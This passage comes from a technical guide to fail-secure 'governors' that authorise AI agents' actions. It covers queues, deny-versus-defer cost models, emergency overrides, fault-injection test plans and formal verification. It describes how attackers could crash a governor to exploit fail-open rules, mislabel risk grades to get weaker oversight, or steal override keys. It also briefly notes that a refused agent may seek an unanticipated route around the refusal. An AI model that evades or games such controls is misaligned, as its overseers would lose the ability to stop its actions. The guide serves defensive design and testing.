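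### Order, dependencies and duplicates

Suppose the agent also proposes an email that reads "Your $120 is on its way". The email breaks no rule, so a governor that checked it alone would permit it at 14:00, while the refund was still waiting. The queue should hold the email until the payment company confirms the refund, because the payment can still fail after the refund gets a PERMIT. If the refund ends in a DENY, the governor should deny the email too.

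Two actions can also end up waiting for each other. The software should check for such a loop before it adds a dependency, and the deadlines will end any loop it misses.

Held actions that count toward the same limit need the reservations described earlier. If two refunds of $120 are waiting with the day's total at $1,950, and the manager raises the limit to $2,100, only one fits, so the governor has to process them one at a time, oldest first.

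The software needs to keep actions in sequence only when they share a customer order or a limit. If it kept the whole queue in strict sequence, a refund that needs only a quick check of the delivery record would wait behind one that needs a manager.

Agents will also propose the same refund again while it waits in the queue. In Fatmi's design, all callers with the same action hash wait for one shared result, so the manager sees one request. As with used permits, the queue should match on the operation key rather than the hash, because separate requests can share a hash.

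Fatmi tested this with 500 callers waiting for one deferred action. After the approval arrived, the result reached callers in a median of 2.1 milliseconds, with a 95th percentile of 8.4 milliseconds, and all 500 received the same decision. This shows that one process on one computer can pass a result to many callers quickly. The test didn't measure how long 500 different actions would take, and Fatmi doesn't state whether the times include the new evaluation. Every caller also stayed waiting inside the running system. If approval takes hours, callers will time out and the governor may restart, so each caller needs an identifier it can use to ask again, as in CIBA.

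### Clearing the backlog after an outage

Suppose the shop's agents propose 5 actions per second, the governor can decide 8 per second, and the governor is down for 10 minutes. When it returns, the queue holds 5 × 600 = 3,000 actions. New actions still arrive at 5 per second, so the backlog shrinks by only 3 per second. Clearing it takes 3,000 ÷ 3 = 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, which is longer than the outage.

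In general, if actions arrive at rate a, the outage lasts T and the governor makes c decisions per second, the time to clear the backlog is:

aT ÷ (c − a)

| Decisions per second | Time to clear 3,000 held actions |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Never |
| 6 | 50 minutes |
| 8 | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| 10 | 10 minutes |
| 130 | 24 seconds |

The bottom row uses the speed of Fatmi's prototype, and at that speed a backlog of this size is a minor problem. Son's governor, which consults a language model and completes about 2.8 checks per second, could not keep up with the arrivals even without an outage. The formula omits retries, which add to the load.

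If the governor takes the oldest action first, a new request that arrives just after the outage waits 375 seconds behind 3,000 held actions, and its caller will have given up long before then. The governor can instead answer new requests immediately and use its spare capacity of 3 decisions per second for the backlog. The total clearing time stays the same, but the last held action now waits 1,000 seconds instead of 375, so the deadline has to allow for this. With a 15-minute deadline, the governor could decide at most 2,700 held actions in the 900 seconds after the outage, and at least 300 would expire.

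### When people are the bottleneck

If the governor defers 40 actions an hour and one human reviewer handles 30, the queue grows by 10 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 80 actions are waiting, and a new one would wait 2 hours and 40 minutes. A deadline can stop the growth, but only because the governor then denies about a quarter of the deferred actions without review. If the reviewer always takes the oldest action first, most of the actions reviewed will be close to the deadline, when the facts are most likely to have changed.

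Waits can be long even when capacity slightly exceeds demand. In the simplest queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and variable review times, the average time from deferral to decision is 1 ÷ (c − a) hours, where c is the reviewer's capacity and a is the arrival rate, both per hour. For a reviewer who handles 30 requests an hour, that is 12 minutes when 25 arrive an hour and an hour when 29 do. MI9's 60-second limit would be too short for this reviewer even with an empty queue, because a review takes two minutes on average.

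The shop can add reviewers or write rules that settle more cases without them. It should also avoid sending reviewers actions that are waiting only because of an outage. One person would need 100 hours to review the 3,000 actions from the 10-minute outage, although the governor could decide most of them alone once it was running again.

#### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had an overload of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests spiked and formed a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

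Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing during a power cut that affected up to 130,000 customers. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and reports that they worked during smaller outages. They failed to scale because one event caused many cars to send the same request at once. Average demand is therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers such a system needs. Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of reviewers, so its account doesn't show how much extra capacity would have been enough.

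Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". In Fatmi's terms, this adds a fact to the state so that fewer actions need a person. The shop could do the same if a courier strike sent hundreds of late-delivery refunds over the daily limit. A manager could confirm the strike once and approve a higher limit for the affected orders. The governor could then evaluate each held refund under the new rule. By contrast, waiving approval because the queue is long would let anyone who could flood the queue get a refund without review.

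## Choosing between deny and defer

When the governor can't decide on the $120 refund, the shop can refuse it or hold it in the queue. Both choices are fail-secure, because nobody gets paid without a PERMIT, so the shop can choose by comparing their drawbacks. A refusal may lose the customer. A held refund takes up storage and attention, and may go through hours later, after the facts have changed.

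### A simple cost model

The two costs can be estimated as follows. (The model and its figures are an invented illustration.)

Cost of denying = q·L

Cost of deferring = q·D + s·H + k

| Symbol | Meaning | Refund | Market order |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the governor would have permitted the action | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| L | Loss if a permitted action never happens | $8 | $20 |
| D | Loss if a permitted action happens late | $0.50 | $15 |
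| s | Chance that the action goes out of date and still passes re-evaluation | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| H | Harm if that happens | $200 | $500 |
| k | Cost of holding and reviewing the action | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| | **Cost of denying** | **$7.60** | **$19.00** |
| | **Cost of deferring** | **about $0.98** | **about $39.55** |

The model multiplies L and D by q because refusing or delaying a forbidden action loses nothing.

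For the refund, H covers a second payment and the work of recovering it. Deferring is much cheaper than denying, so the shop should defer.

The market order comes from an agent that trades shares. The trading firm should deny the order because most of the expected profit disappears if it is late, and a purchase based on an old price could lose $500.

### Which inputs change the result

Deferring is cheaper when:

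q(L − D) > s·H + k

The left side is the value that waiting preserves, and the right side is the risk and expense of waiting. Changing one input at a time gives these thresholds:

| Input | Deferring the refund stays cheaper while | Deferring the market order becomes cheaper if |
|---|---|---|
| s | s is below 3.4% | s is below 0.89% |
| H | H is below $6,825 | H is below $89 |
| D | D is below $7.47 | Never, even with no loss from delay |
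| L | L is above $1.03 | L is above $41.63 |
| k | k is below about $6.93 | Never |
| q | q is above 6.7% | Never |

The refund result holds even if the estimates are far off. If a person spends two minutes on the review at $30 an hour, k rises to $1.30, but deferring still costs only about $1.98.

For the market order, s·H accounts for $25 of the $39.55. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* calls the underlying error "stale-decision execution", where a decision was valid when made but the case changed before the agent acted. s is the chance that the facts change during the wait multiplied by the chance that the new evaluation misses the change. If the price moves against the order half the time and the evaluation misses 10% of those moves, s is 0.05. Writing a maximum price into the order might cut the misses to 1%. Deferring would then cost $17.05, slightly less than denying.

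A shorter wait also lowers the cost of deferring. If the governor recovers after two seconds, D might be $1 and s might be 0.002, so deferring would cost $2.25. The firm could therefore defer market orders for a few seconds, then deny any that are still waiting.

The basic model assumes that every held action gets an answer before its deadline. If a fraction e expires instead, the cost of deferring is roughly:

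(1 − e)(q·D + s·H) + e·q·L + k

If 10% of refunds expire, deferring costs about $1.67. It stays cheaper than denying until about 96% expire, which could happen if the queue held far more refunds than its reviewers could handle.

An outage denial may also do less harm than the model predicts, because the agent can propose the refund again when the governor returns. L then falls towards D. But the shop depends on the agent to remember the refund, and the agent may not if its session has ended.

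The model uses averages, so it is a poor guide to losses the shop couldn't survive. If H would bankrupt the shop, then even when s is low, it should deny the action or require a person to check it again just before it runs.

Operators can estimate q from the share of similar actions that the governor permitted in the past. The other costs need judgement, and it is easy to write down figures that contradict one's own priorities. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, state that missed fraud costs vastly more than blocking a legitimate transaction. Yet their system, RiskGate, learns its alarm thresholds from these scores:

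| | RiskGate blocks | RiskGate allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous action | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Normal action | −2.0 | +0.5 |

The right choice scores 2.5 points more than the wrong one in both rows, so blocking has the higher expected score only when an action is more likely than not to be anomalous. That threshold is far too high if missing fraud is worse than blocking a legitimate action.

### The choice by type of action

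An operator can't estimate six numbers for every action, but can set a default for each type.

| Type of action | Example | If no decision is available | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up a delivery date | Deny, and let the agent ask again | Asking again is cheap, and an old answer may be useless |
| Reversible write | Change a note on an order | Defer | Someone can undo an outdated change, so H is small |
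| Irreversible write | Pay a refund or send an email | Defer if the governor can check the facts again; otherwise deny | H is large, so the result depends on s |
| Time-critical action | Place a market order | Deny, or defer for a few seconds | Delay soon costs almost as much as refusal |
| One step of a sequence | Order a replacement after cancelling the original | Defer the step and everything that depends on it | A refusal can leave the earlier steps half finished |

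A tool's name is not enough to place it in this table. Reading a customer's address changes no data, but nobody can undo the disclosure, so the read belongs with the irreversible actions. A change to a delivery note is reversible only until the courier reads it.

Some systems refuse an action only after running it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes pre-action denial, which stops the action, from post-action denial, which lets it run and withholds the result. Post-action denial may be enough for a database lookup, since the agent never sees the data. It is useless for a refund, because the money has already been sent. A product that offers only post-action denial may still describe its enforcement as "enabled", so an operator should check which kind each tool supports.

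Refusing one step in a sequence can lose more than that step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a Block outcome that ends the whole task as a failure, and a Steer outcome that can pause the task, save the steps so far and resume later. If the governor fails at step nine, Block discards the first eight steps too, so L has to include them. If the shop's agent has cancelled the order for the broken grinder but can't get a decision on the replacement, the customer has neither. Ordering the replacement before cancelling the original would avoid this.

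### What the agent does in the meantime

The agent should stop if everything left in its task depends on the missing decision. It can save its work and report that the refund is waiting.

The agent often has other work, such as another customer's question, but that work must not rely on the refund going through. If the agent assumes the $120 has gone out and closes the complaint, it will have to reopen the case after a DENY.

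While the agent waits for the governor's answer, it can prepare for either outcome. For example, it might draft one message for a successful refund and another for a refusal, and send neither yet. An agent that gathers all its facts first and leaves payments until last has less to undo if the governor fails. A refused agent may look for another route to its goal, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that this could be a route nobody anticipated.

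### Whether every action should stop in an outage

Designers disagree about whether an outage should stop every action.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* takes the strictest position, which is to block all agents where regulation requires the governor's guarantees. Any timeout then leads to Block.

The paper's goal is to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations below a limit, and blocking reduces the work completed. The paper pairs its strict default with redundancy and health monitoring, which make outages rarer.

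In *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), a lower-risk action may run even if its safety check takes too long, provided that the system logs it and refers it for later review. If the check for a high-risk action takes too long, the system blocks the action and opens a priority case for review. High-risk actions include irreversible operations, the use of privileged tools and physical actions with a large impact. If timeouts continue, a circuit breaker puts the system into a degraded mode so that one slow component doesn't bring down the rest.

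The exception makes sense if an action can do little harm and people need a quick answer. But Malomgré and Simoens offer no evidence on how the exception performs in an outage. Their two demonstrations concern updates to the safety check. In one, a simulated patient-messaging assistant referred 9 of 15 cases for review at first and none after two updates.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a governor that controls robots and blocks by default. They admit that blocking can itself cause failures in time-critical work. With robots, a refusal can also have physical consequences. They suggest backup components, formal checks of the rules and a watchdog that monitors the governor, but leave these to future work.

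The three positions partly reflect differences in how much harm comes from stopping an agent and from letting it act unchecked. A regulated bank may lose more from one uncontrolled action than from an hour without agents. Blocking an office assistant from reading a calendar wastes time for little benefit, and stopping a robot may be more dangerous than letting it continue.

### Letting low-risk actions run

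A rule might let agents look up orders if the governor doesn't answer within two seconds. Even if a responsible person wrote this rule deliberately and in advance, it is fail-open, because the agent gains authority during the outage that it lacked before. The same test distinguished a fail-open rule from a lease in a network partition. The rule also violates Fatmi's requirement that nothing runs without an explicit PERMIT.

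The case for the rule is that random outages make it cheap. Suppose the governor would permit 99.9% of lookups, a refused lookup costs $0.20 in lost time, and a forbidden one does $5 of harm. (These figures are also invented.) Denying costs about 20 cents per lookup, and running unchecked costs half a cent on average:

(1 − 0.999) × $5 = $0.005

That calculation fails if someone can cause the outage. An attacker who controls an agent would crash the governor and then send only forbidden lookups, each of which does $5 of harm. Each lookup looks low-risk on its own, but at ten per second the agent could copy 6,000 customers' addresses in ten minutes, which is a serious leak.

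Causing the outage may not take much skill, because one busy agent can make other agents' requests time out, as with Son's single queue.

The shop can avoid the problem by granting the permission at all times, not only during an outage. If it is willing to let agents look up delivery dates without a decision from the governor, it can sign a standing permit for those lookups. The permit should list the tool and the fields an agent may read, expire after a set period, and limit the number of lookups per hour. The executor then applies the same rule whether or not the governor is working, so an attacker gains nothing by crashing the governor.

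The drawback is that the governor no longer examines each lookup, even when it is available. If the shop finds that unacceptable, it is relying on the governor to catch something, and the lookups are too risky to run without it.

If an operator still chooses to fail open for some actions, three details matter.

The executor must know which actions qualify without asking the governor. The fallback in Malomgré and Simoens's design depends on an action's risk level, so a system that calculates that level inside the failed component cannot choose a fallback. A fixed list stored with the executor avoids this problem. Any action missing from the list should count as high-risk.

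The executor must save the log entry before it runs the action. If the log is also down, the exception does not apply, and the executor should refuse.

The log also needs a separate label for these actions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* calls them "unevaluated", meaning that nobody knows whether they complied with the rules. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions, the governor evaluates 600, and 540 of those comply. The compliance rate among evaluated actions is 90%. Counting the 400 unevaluated actions as compliant raises it to 94%, and counting them as violations lowers it to 54%. Both figures would look plausible in a report. Once the governor recovers, it can evaluate the recorded actions and replace the label with the result, though it can't undo their effects.

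### Grading actions by risk

Dividing actions into high-risk and low-risk is a crude form of grading. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a common way to record finer grades. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, an internet standards body, and it has no formal standing.

Before an action proceeds, the system assigns it a risk level, which determines how much oversight it needs. For agents' actions, the draft's options range from autonomous execution, to preparing the action for a person to confirm, to blocking it until a person authorises it. The draft lets each operator decide how to measure risk.

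The grades can also determine what an agent does in an outage. The last column is one way to apply them under the default-deny rule:

| Oversight | Shop example | Without a governor |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous execution | Look up a delivery date | Deny and ask again, or use a standing permit |
| Draft, then human confirmation | Email a customer | Keep writing drafts, but send nothing |
| Block until a person authorises it | Refund more than $150 | Hold the request; a person's approval alone does not release it |

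The middle grade is useful in an outage because writing a draft has no outside effect. When the governor is reachable again, a person can confirm the finished email and the governor can evaluate it.

Zagarella requires every action to meet its oversight requirement before it proceeds, and allows nothing to bypass the check. A low risk grade therefore reduces the oversight an action needs, but the system must still check that the requirement is met. This rule conflicts with the exception that lets low-risk actions run after a timeout.

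Grading also gives attackers a new target. If someone can make a refund look like a low-risk action, the system applies weaker oversight and never issues a DENY that might alert the operator. If a fail-open exception also covers low-risk actions, the refund would run unchecked in the next outage. The operator should therefore set grades by tool and amount, ignore the agent's own description of the risk, and follow the draft's advice to watch for grades that drift below those of similar past actions.

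The draft also describes how to adjust grades over time. One failed check of an agent's work immediately raises the oversight for that class of action, and only a sustained run of successes lowers it again. This is sensible after real mistakes, but the software should not count denials caused by an outage, just as it should not count them under the rules that stop an agent after repeated denials.

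### When stopping midway is dangerous

Deny and defer are safe only if nothing gets worse while the action waits. If a robot arm is holding a heavy box above a workbench and the governor refuses the next movement, the arm freezes with the box in the air, and its grip may fail. Qin and colleagues note that robots often can't pause safely unless the system has saved the state of the task.

Such a task needs a prepared safe state, a condition the machine can reach and stay in without further decisions. The right state depends on the task. The arm might lower the box to the bench and apply its brakes. A driverless car should usually leave the traffic lane before it stops, as Waymo's stranded cars showed in San Francisco. Software that has changed half the prices in a shop might restore the old ones, but it should finish the update if undoing it would be riskier.

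The governor can keep permission explicit by approving the task and its safe ending together, before the task starts. The executor stores both and begins the safe ending if the governor's regular signal stops, without asking for another decision. Losing the signal affects when the arm lowers the box, but the governor has already approved lowering it. An attacker who cuts the connection can halt the robots' work but can't make them do anything the governor hadn't approved.

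The governor must also confirm, before it permits the task, that the robot can reach the safe state from every stage. If the arm can't put the box down safely halfway through a lift, the governor should permit the whole lift or none of it, because refusing midway is much worse than refusing before the lift starts.

Preparing a recovery doesn't guarantee that it works. Qin and colleagues simulated a robot arm on a mobile base, running 1,000 trials per condition. The robot recovered from 93% of failures with all their safeguards, but only 31% when they removed the component that manages recovery. Even with all the safeguards, attempts to return to an earlier state succeeded only 53.3% of the time. Some actions had no earlier state to return to, and an attempt could fail even when the action was reversible. They note that on a real robot, a failed attempt often leaves the arm unable to reach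 a safe position.

The robot also has to detect that something is wrong. In the main experiment, the monitor missed 38.7% of the violations that occurred while a task was running. It detected a person who was too close only 24.8% of the time, largely because it watched for people in only one of the simulated settings. A missing signal from the governor is easier to detect than these violations, but the robot still needs its own sensors to detect danger.

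Some decisions are too fast for a separate governor to check. Qin and colleagues measured less than one microsecond for almost every check in their simulation, but estimate that messages in a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. That delay is acceptable for a movement controller that runs every 1 to 10 milliseconds, but may be too long for a collision-avoidance reflex or a motor controller that runs thousands of times per second. Qin and colleagues recommend leaving such protection to the controller or to a hardware interlock, a physical device that prevents a dangerous movement.

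The governor can still set limits in advance, such as a maximum speed and an area the arm may not leave. The controller then enforces these limits on its own, as the cooling plant's thermostat does.

### Emergency overrides

A prepared safe state covers only emergencies that somebody foresaw. Suppose the shop learns that a batch of coffee grinders can catch fire and wants its agent to email a warning to 4,000 buyers. The governor is down, so the executor refuses to send the emails. Here q is close to 1 and L could include a serious injury, so a default that suits ordinary messages would be a terrible choice.

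An emergency override, often called "break-glass" access, lets authorised people act when the usual controls stop them. An official override prevents harm in such cases and gives staff an alternative to improvised ones. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* lists ungoverned database edits, payment routes and overrides among the ways people bypass a governor. If the shop has no official override, employees may share an administrator's password, and nobody will know afterwards who used it.

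Marín and Chaudhary argue against overrides that loosen controls while a system is running. An attacker who steals the operator's credentials can use the override too, and so can a dishonest employee or anyone given access by mistake. The controls still appear to be on, so nobody looks for the intrusion. Marín and Chaudhary cite reports of security incidents in several industries but have no measurements from their own system.

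Their alternative is a governor whose automatic adjustments can only tighten the rules. If the governor can't tighten them further and the agent is about to leave its safe range, the governor activates a kill switch. This prevents an attacker from tricking the automatic part of the system into relaxing its limits.

Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that if the system becomes too strict, it can't correct itself, so an operator has to loosen its restrictions from outside. Anyone who steals that operator's access gains much the same power as someone who steals an override, so the important factor is how much a single use of that power can unlock.

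An override that turns off the executor's checks lets any action through. A safer design keeps the checks on and gives designated people a separate key for signing emergency permits.

| | Switching off the checks | Emergency permit |
|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Any action | One action, identified by its hash |
| Who can use it | Anyone with an operator's access | Two designated people, each with their own key |
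| When it ends | When someone restores the checks | After one use, or after ten minutes |
| What one stolen credential gives an attacker | Full use of the tools | Nothing without the second key |
| What the log contains | Perhaps only that someone changed a setting | Both signatures, the action and the reason |

The executor checks an emergency permit's signatures, hash, time limit and single-use mark as usual. It can't confirm the state of the policy or the facts without the governor, so the two people take responsibility for checking them. For the fire warning, they would confirm the list of buyers and the text of the email, and the permit would cover only that mailing.

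This changes who makes the decision, but the execution rule still requires one. The shop has to state in its policy that these two people together may do the evaluation for a short list of actions, up to a fixed total, and the executor enforces both limits. The executor should accept emergency permits whether or not the governor appears to be running, because it can't reliably detect an outage and authority shouldn't depend on one. The list must therefore include only actions that the shop could accept these two people permitting on any day.

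Staff should use these permits to supply a missing decision, not to reverse a policy denial. If the governor refuses a second refund because the rules forbid it, the shop should change the rule or correct the facts, then ask again. The agent must never hold either key, and its request for an emergency permit shouldn't count as evidence of an emergency. After the outage, the operator enters each action into the governor's records and checks it against the rules.

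Overrides that only restrict agents need fewer safeguards. Qin and colleagues use "human override" partly in this sense, for a gate that blocks certain risky requests unless someone has approved them. In their simulation, the gate blocked every unapproved request, and without it all of them went through. The approvals were random, so the simulation didn't measure how well people judge such requests.

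Any employee can be given a button that stops all refunds, but restarting them should require more authority. The button can still cause an outage, so an operator who gives it to many people has another reason not to let any action run merely because the governor has not responded.

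## Testing that a governor fails securely

A governor may handle thousands of refunds correctly without a crash or a lost reply. Testers can't wait for these failures to happen at the right moment, so they cause them on purpose and check whether any action runs without permission. This method is called fault injection.

### How to inject a fault

A common way to inject faults is to put a small program, an interceptor, on the link between two components. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places interceptors between agents and their tools, language models and guardrail checks, which leaves the agents' logic unchanged. Each injection specifies a link, a trigger and a fault. For the $120 refund, the link could run from the governor to the wrapper, with the third refund request as the trigger and a delay of 140 milliseconds as the fault.

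The interceptor also keeps its own record of every fault it causes. Without that record, a tester might conclude that the governor survived a fault that never happened.

The fault injector in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) disrupts a random 20% of an agent's tool calls by default. It then allows up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so about 2% of all calls fail permanently. This is a reasonable way to test how agents cope with unreliable tools, but random faults rarely occur in the brief interval between a governor's decision and its log entry. A tester should inject faults into such intervals deliberately, and use random faults to look for problems that nobody foresaw. When a test finds a violation, the framework in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*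 (2026) saves the random seed and the fault schedule, so engineers can replay the same failure after a repair.

The agent's proposals should stay the same across fault trials. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) fixes the language model's proposals before the trials begin, so differences in the results can't come from changes in the model's output.

### Why the test has to watch the executor

A timeout message doesn't prove that an action stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested what six open-source agent frameworks do when an operator pauses or cancels an agent's work or sets a time limit on it. In LangGraph, its JavaScript version and Microsoft's Agent Framework, an action could still take effect after the caller had received a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK avoided the problem for one type of tool by not attaching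 its own time limit to tools of that type.

A test that reads only the caller's messages would miss these late actions. The tester needs a record made where effects occur, and has to keep checking it after the caller gives up. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) keeps such a record separate from the tested system's own log, so that a tester can detect when an action took effect twice even though the reply was "ok". The shop could use a stand-in payment company that records every payment request.

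### A test plan

The plan below uses the $120 refund, a waiting limit of 100 milliseconds, and permits that last 60 seconds.

| Fault | What the tester does | Expected result at the executor |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the process | Stops the governor abruptly during an evaluation | No payment for that refund; permits issued earlier still work once each, until they expire |
| Delay the reply past the limit | Holds a PERMIT for 140 milliseconds | No payment under that request, even after the PERMIT arrives |
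| Drop traffic in one direction only | Lets requests reach the governor but discards its replies | No payment, although the governor's log contains a PERMIT |
| Remove the policy file | Deletes the file and restarts the governor | No payments under new permits |
| Fill the decision log's disk | Leaves no room for another record | No payments under new permits, because the governor can't save its decisions |
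| Shift a clock | Sets the executor's clock back two minutes | No payment under an expired permit |
| Restart with actions pending | Restarts the governor while one refund awaits a manager and another has an unknown outcome | No payment for the first without a new PERMIT, and at most one payment in total for the second |

The clock test is probably the hardest to pass. Suppose a permit expired unused at 10:01, and at 10:02 the tester sets the executor's clock back to 10:00. An executor that relies on its own clock will treat the permit as valid and pay. To pass the test, the executor has to compare its clock with another source and refuse every permit if the two differ by more than the allowance for clock error. Setting the clock forward is less dangerous because it only makes the executor refuse new permits as expired.

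Unplugging a network cable cannot replace dropping traffic in one direction, because it stops both the request and the reply. The tester should repeat the one-way test on the link that carries revocations to the executor. If the shop lets a disconnected executor accept permits, a revoked permit may still work, but no later than 61 seconds after it was issued, assuming a clock error of up to half a second.

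Deleting the policy file may have no effect at first, because a running governor can keep the rules in memory. An empty file needs a separate test, since the faulty wrapper shown earlier treats an empty list of rules as permission.

The restart test also catches software that repeats finished work. When a LangGraph run resumes after an approval, the interrupted step starts again from the beginning. Khan found that an action placed before the approval point therefore ran twice.

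Every test also needs a permitted refund that succeeds before the fault and another that succeeds after it. Otherwise, an agent with no connection to the payment service would pass every row. Khan took a similar precaution when testing a restriction on writing files. The test first confirmed that the operating system blocked a forbidden write, so a machine without the restriction could not produce a false pass.

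The tester should also run the plan on a wrapper with a known fault, such as the one that ignores errors. If the plan misses the fault, it needs repair. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* includes a deliberately crude version that tries another supplier after every error and so risks causing an effect twice.

### Four measures

Four measures summarise the results:

- Executions without a valid permit: the number of actions that took effect although the executor had no valid permit for them. The target is zero. A plain count is easier to interpret than Fatmi's coverage figure.
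- Outage denials per thousand actions: 1,000 times the number of actions that ended in an outage denial, divided by the number of actions proposed. An action that succeeds on its second attempt counts as one action with no denial.
- Age of held actions: how long each deferred action has waited. The operator should watch the oldest one, and include actions that are still waiting. An average over finished actions would look excellent if the queue had lost the difficult ones.
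- Time to normal service after recovery: the time from the end of the fault until permitted actions go through as often and as quickly as before, with no backlog from the outage.

A governor that refuses everything would score well on the first measure alone, because it never lets an unauthorised action through. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* includes for comparison a "stop-all" version that stops at every error.

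If the governor labels all its refusals as policy denials, it will record no outage denials and no held actions, so measuring outage denials doesn't solve this problem. The fourth measure exposes such a governor, because normal service requires permitted refunds to go through.

The next table compares four governors in the invented outage from the backlog example. Proposals arrive at 5 per second, and each governor is unavailable for 10 minutes, then makes 8 decisions per second, giving priority to new requests. The test lasts an hour, the rules allow every action, and nobody retries.

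| Governor | Executions without a valid permit | Outage denials per 1,000 actions | Greatest age of a held action | Time to normal service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything, citing policy | 0 | 0 | No held actions | Never |
| Fails open | 3,000 | 0 | No held actions | Immediate |
| Denies during the outage | 0 | 167 | No held actions | Immediate |
| Defers during the outage | 0 | 0 | 16 min 40 s | 16 min 40 s |

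The first column alone can't distinguish the two fail-secure governors at the bottom from the one that refuses everything.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) uses similar measures for AI systems in general. It injects 23 kinds of fault into a system with six components and measures recovery time, detection time, the number of components affected, and the share of simultaneous requests affected. Measuring detection time would also be useful for a governor, since a silent failure in one region could otherwise last for hours.

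### Faramesh's 200 trials

Fatmi reports one test of how Faramesh behaves under failure. All 200 trials with a timeout or a kill switch ended in DENY or DEFER. Like the rest of the benchmark, the trials ran on one computer.

In the simulated workload, which the preprint describes separately, approvals for deferred actions arrive after a random delay centred near 50 milliseconds. The test program injects missing context into 1% of actions and timeouts into 0.5%. Fatmi doesn't state whether the 200 trials used these settings. The trials were probably a separate run, because the default five repetitions of 10,000 actions would produce about 250 timeouts even without the kill switch.

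The simulated approvals are much faster than real ones, which may take a manager an hour. If 50 milliseconds is the median, the stated spread puts 95% of the simulated approvals between about 19 and 133 milliseconds.

The trials may not include a crash either. A kill switch usually makes a running governor stop approving actions, and that governor can still answer DENY, while one whose process has died can't answer at all. Fatmi doesn't explain whether the kill switch stopped approvals or killed the process, or how many of the 200 trials used it.

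Fatmi reports no test of a real network partition. The 200 trials cover one of the seven faults in the test plan, the late reply, and possibly a second, the killed process.

### How much a clean result shows

Let p be the true chance that an action runs without permission in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

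(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Fatmi's result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 0.5% of the requests time out, as in Fatmi's workload, the governor faces 50 timeouts a day. At a failure rate of 1.5%, about three unauthorised actions would get through every four days. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, one would get through about every 200 days.

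Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. These trials take 50 minutes at 100 milliseconds each, but about three and a half days on one machine if each requires a ten-second restart, so a tester might run them on several machines at once.

Repeating one fault many times gives weaker evidence than the formula implies, as with Faramesh's repeated misuse tests. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* has 2,400 test episodes, from 12 scenarios, 50 variations of the request and four versions of the system, but it warns that the 50 variations repeat the same faults and are not 50 independent kinds of fault. The tester should vary the moment of failure, the load and the order of events. Even then, the limit applies only to the faults tested, so passing every timeout test is no evidence that the governor fails securely when a disk is full.

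### Formal checking

Tests can miss a rare order of events, such as a cancellation that arrives just as another worker approves the same action. A model checker avoids this by examining every possible order in a simplified model of the system.

TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called TLC visits every state that a limited model can reach and checks that a chosen condition holds in each. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) suggests "no execution without authorization" as one such condition. It says formal methods can verify the deterministic controls around a language model, though not the model's open-ended reasoning. If TLC finds a violation, it outputs the steps that led to it. *AgentRFC* (2026) reuses those steps to test the real software.

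#### What Khan's proof covers

Khan built a gate called SoundGate, which every action must pass before it takes effect, and checked its design formally. The checks cover four properties:

- The gate holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It never releases a rejected action.
- It releases each action at most once.
- After an operator cancels a run, it releases nothing more from that run.

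TLC checked up to 75 million states of the model and found no violation. TLC can handle only a limited number of runs and actions, so Khan also used a proof system, TLAPS, to cover any number of them. Other proofs cover recovery from a log that a crash left half written.

Checking the design exposed two bugs. In one, two runs used the same label for different actions, and one run's entry could overwrite the other's. The other bug was in the order of steps the software follows when it compacts its log. Neither bug is apparent from the four properties alone, so the check was useful even though the properties sound obvious.

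#### What the proof assumes

The proven guarantee applies only if every action with an outside effect waits for the gate to release it. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate. If a programmer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the result is an error instead of an unchecked action. Tools that can affect the outside world through shared files or memory need further restrictions.

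The proof also covers a model of the gate, not the actual program the shop would run. Khan compared the two on 12 million operations and found no differences. By the earlier formula, the rate of differences is at most about 1 in 4 million, if the operations resemble real use. This is strong evidence that the program matches the model, but it is not a proof.

Khan also assumes that approvals come from the authorised person and that nobody has tampered with the gate. The contract deliberately excludes liveness, so a gate that held every approval request forever would satisfy it. Testers therefore have to combine the proof with measurements of denials and delays.

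#### Other models

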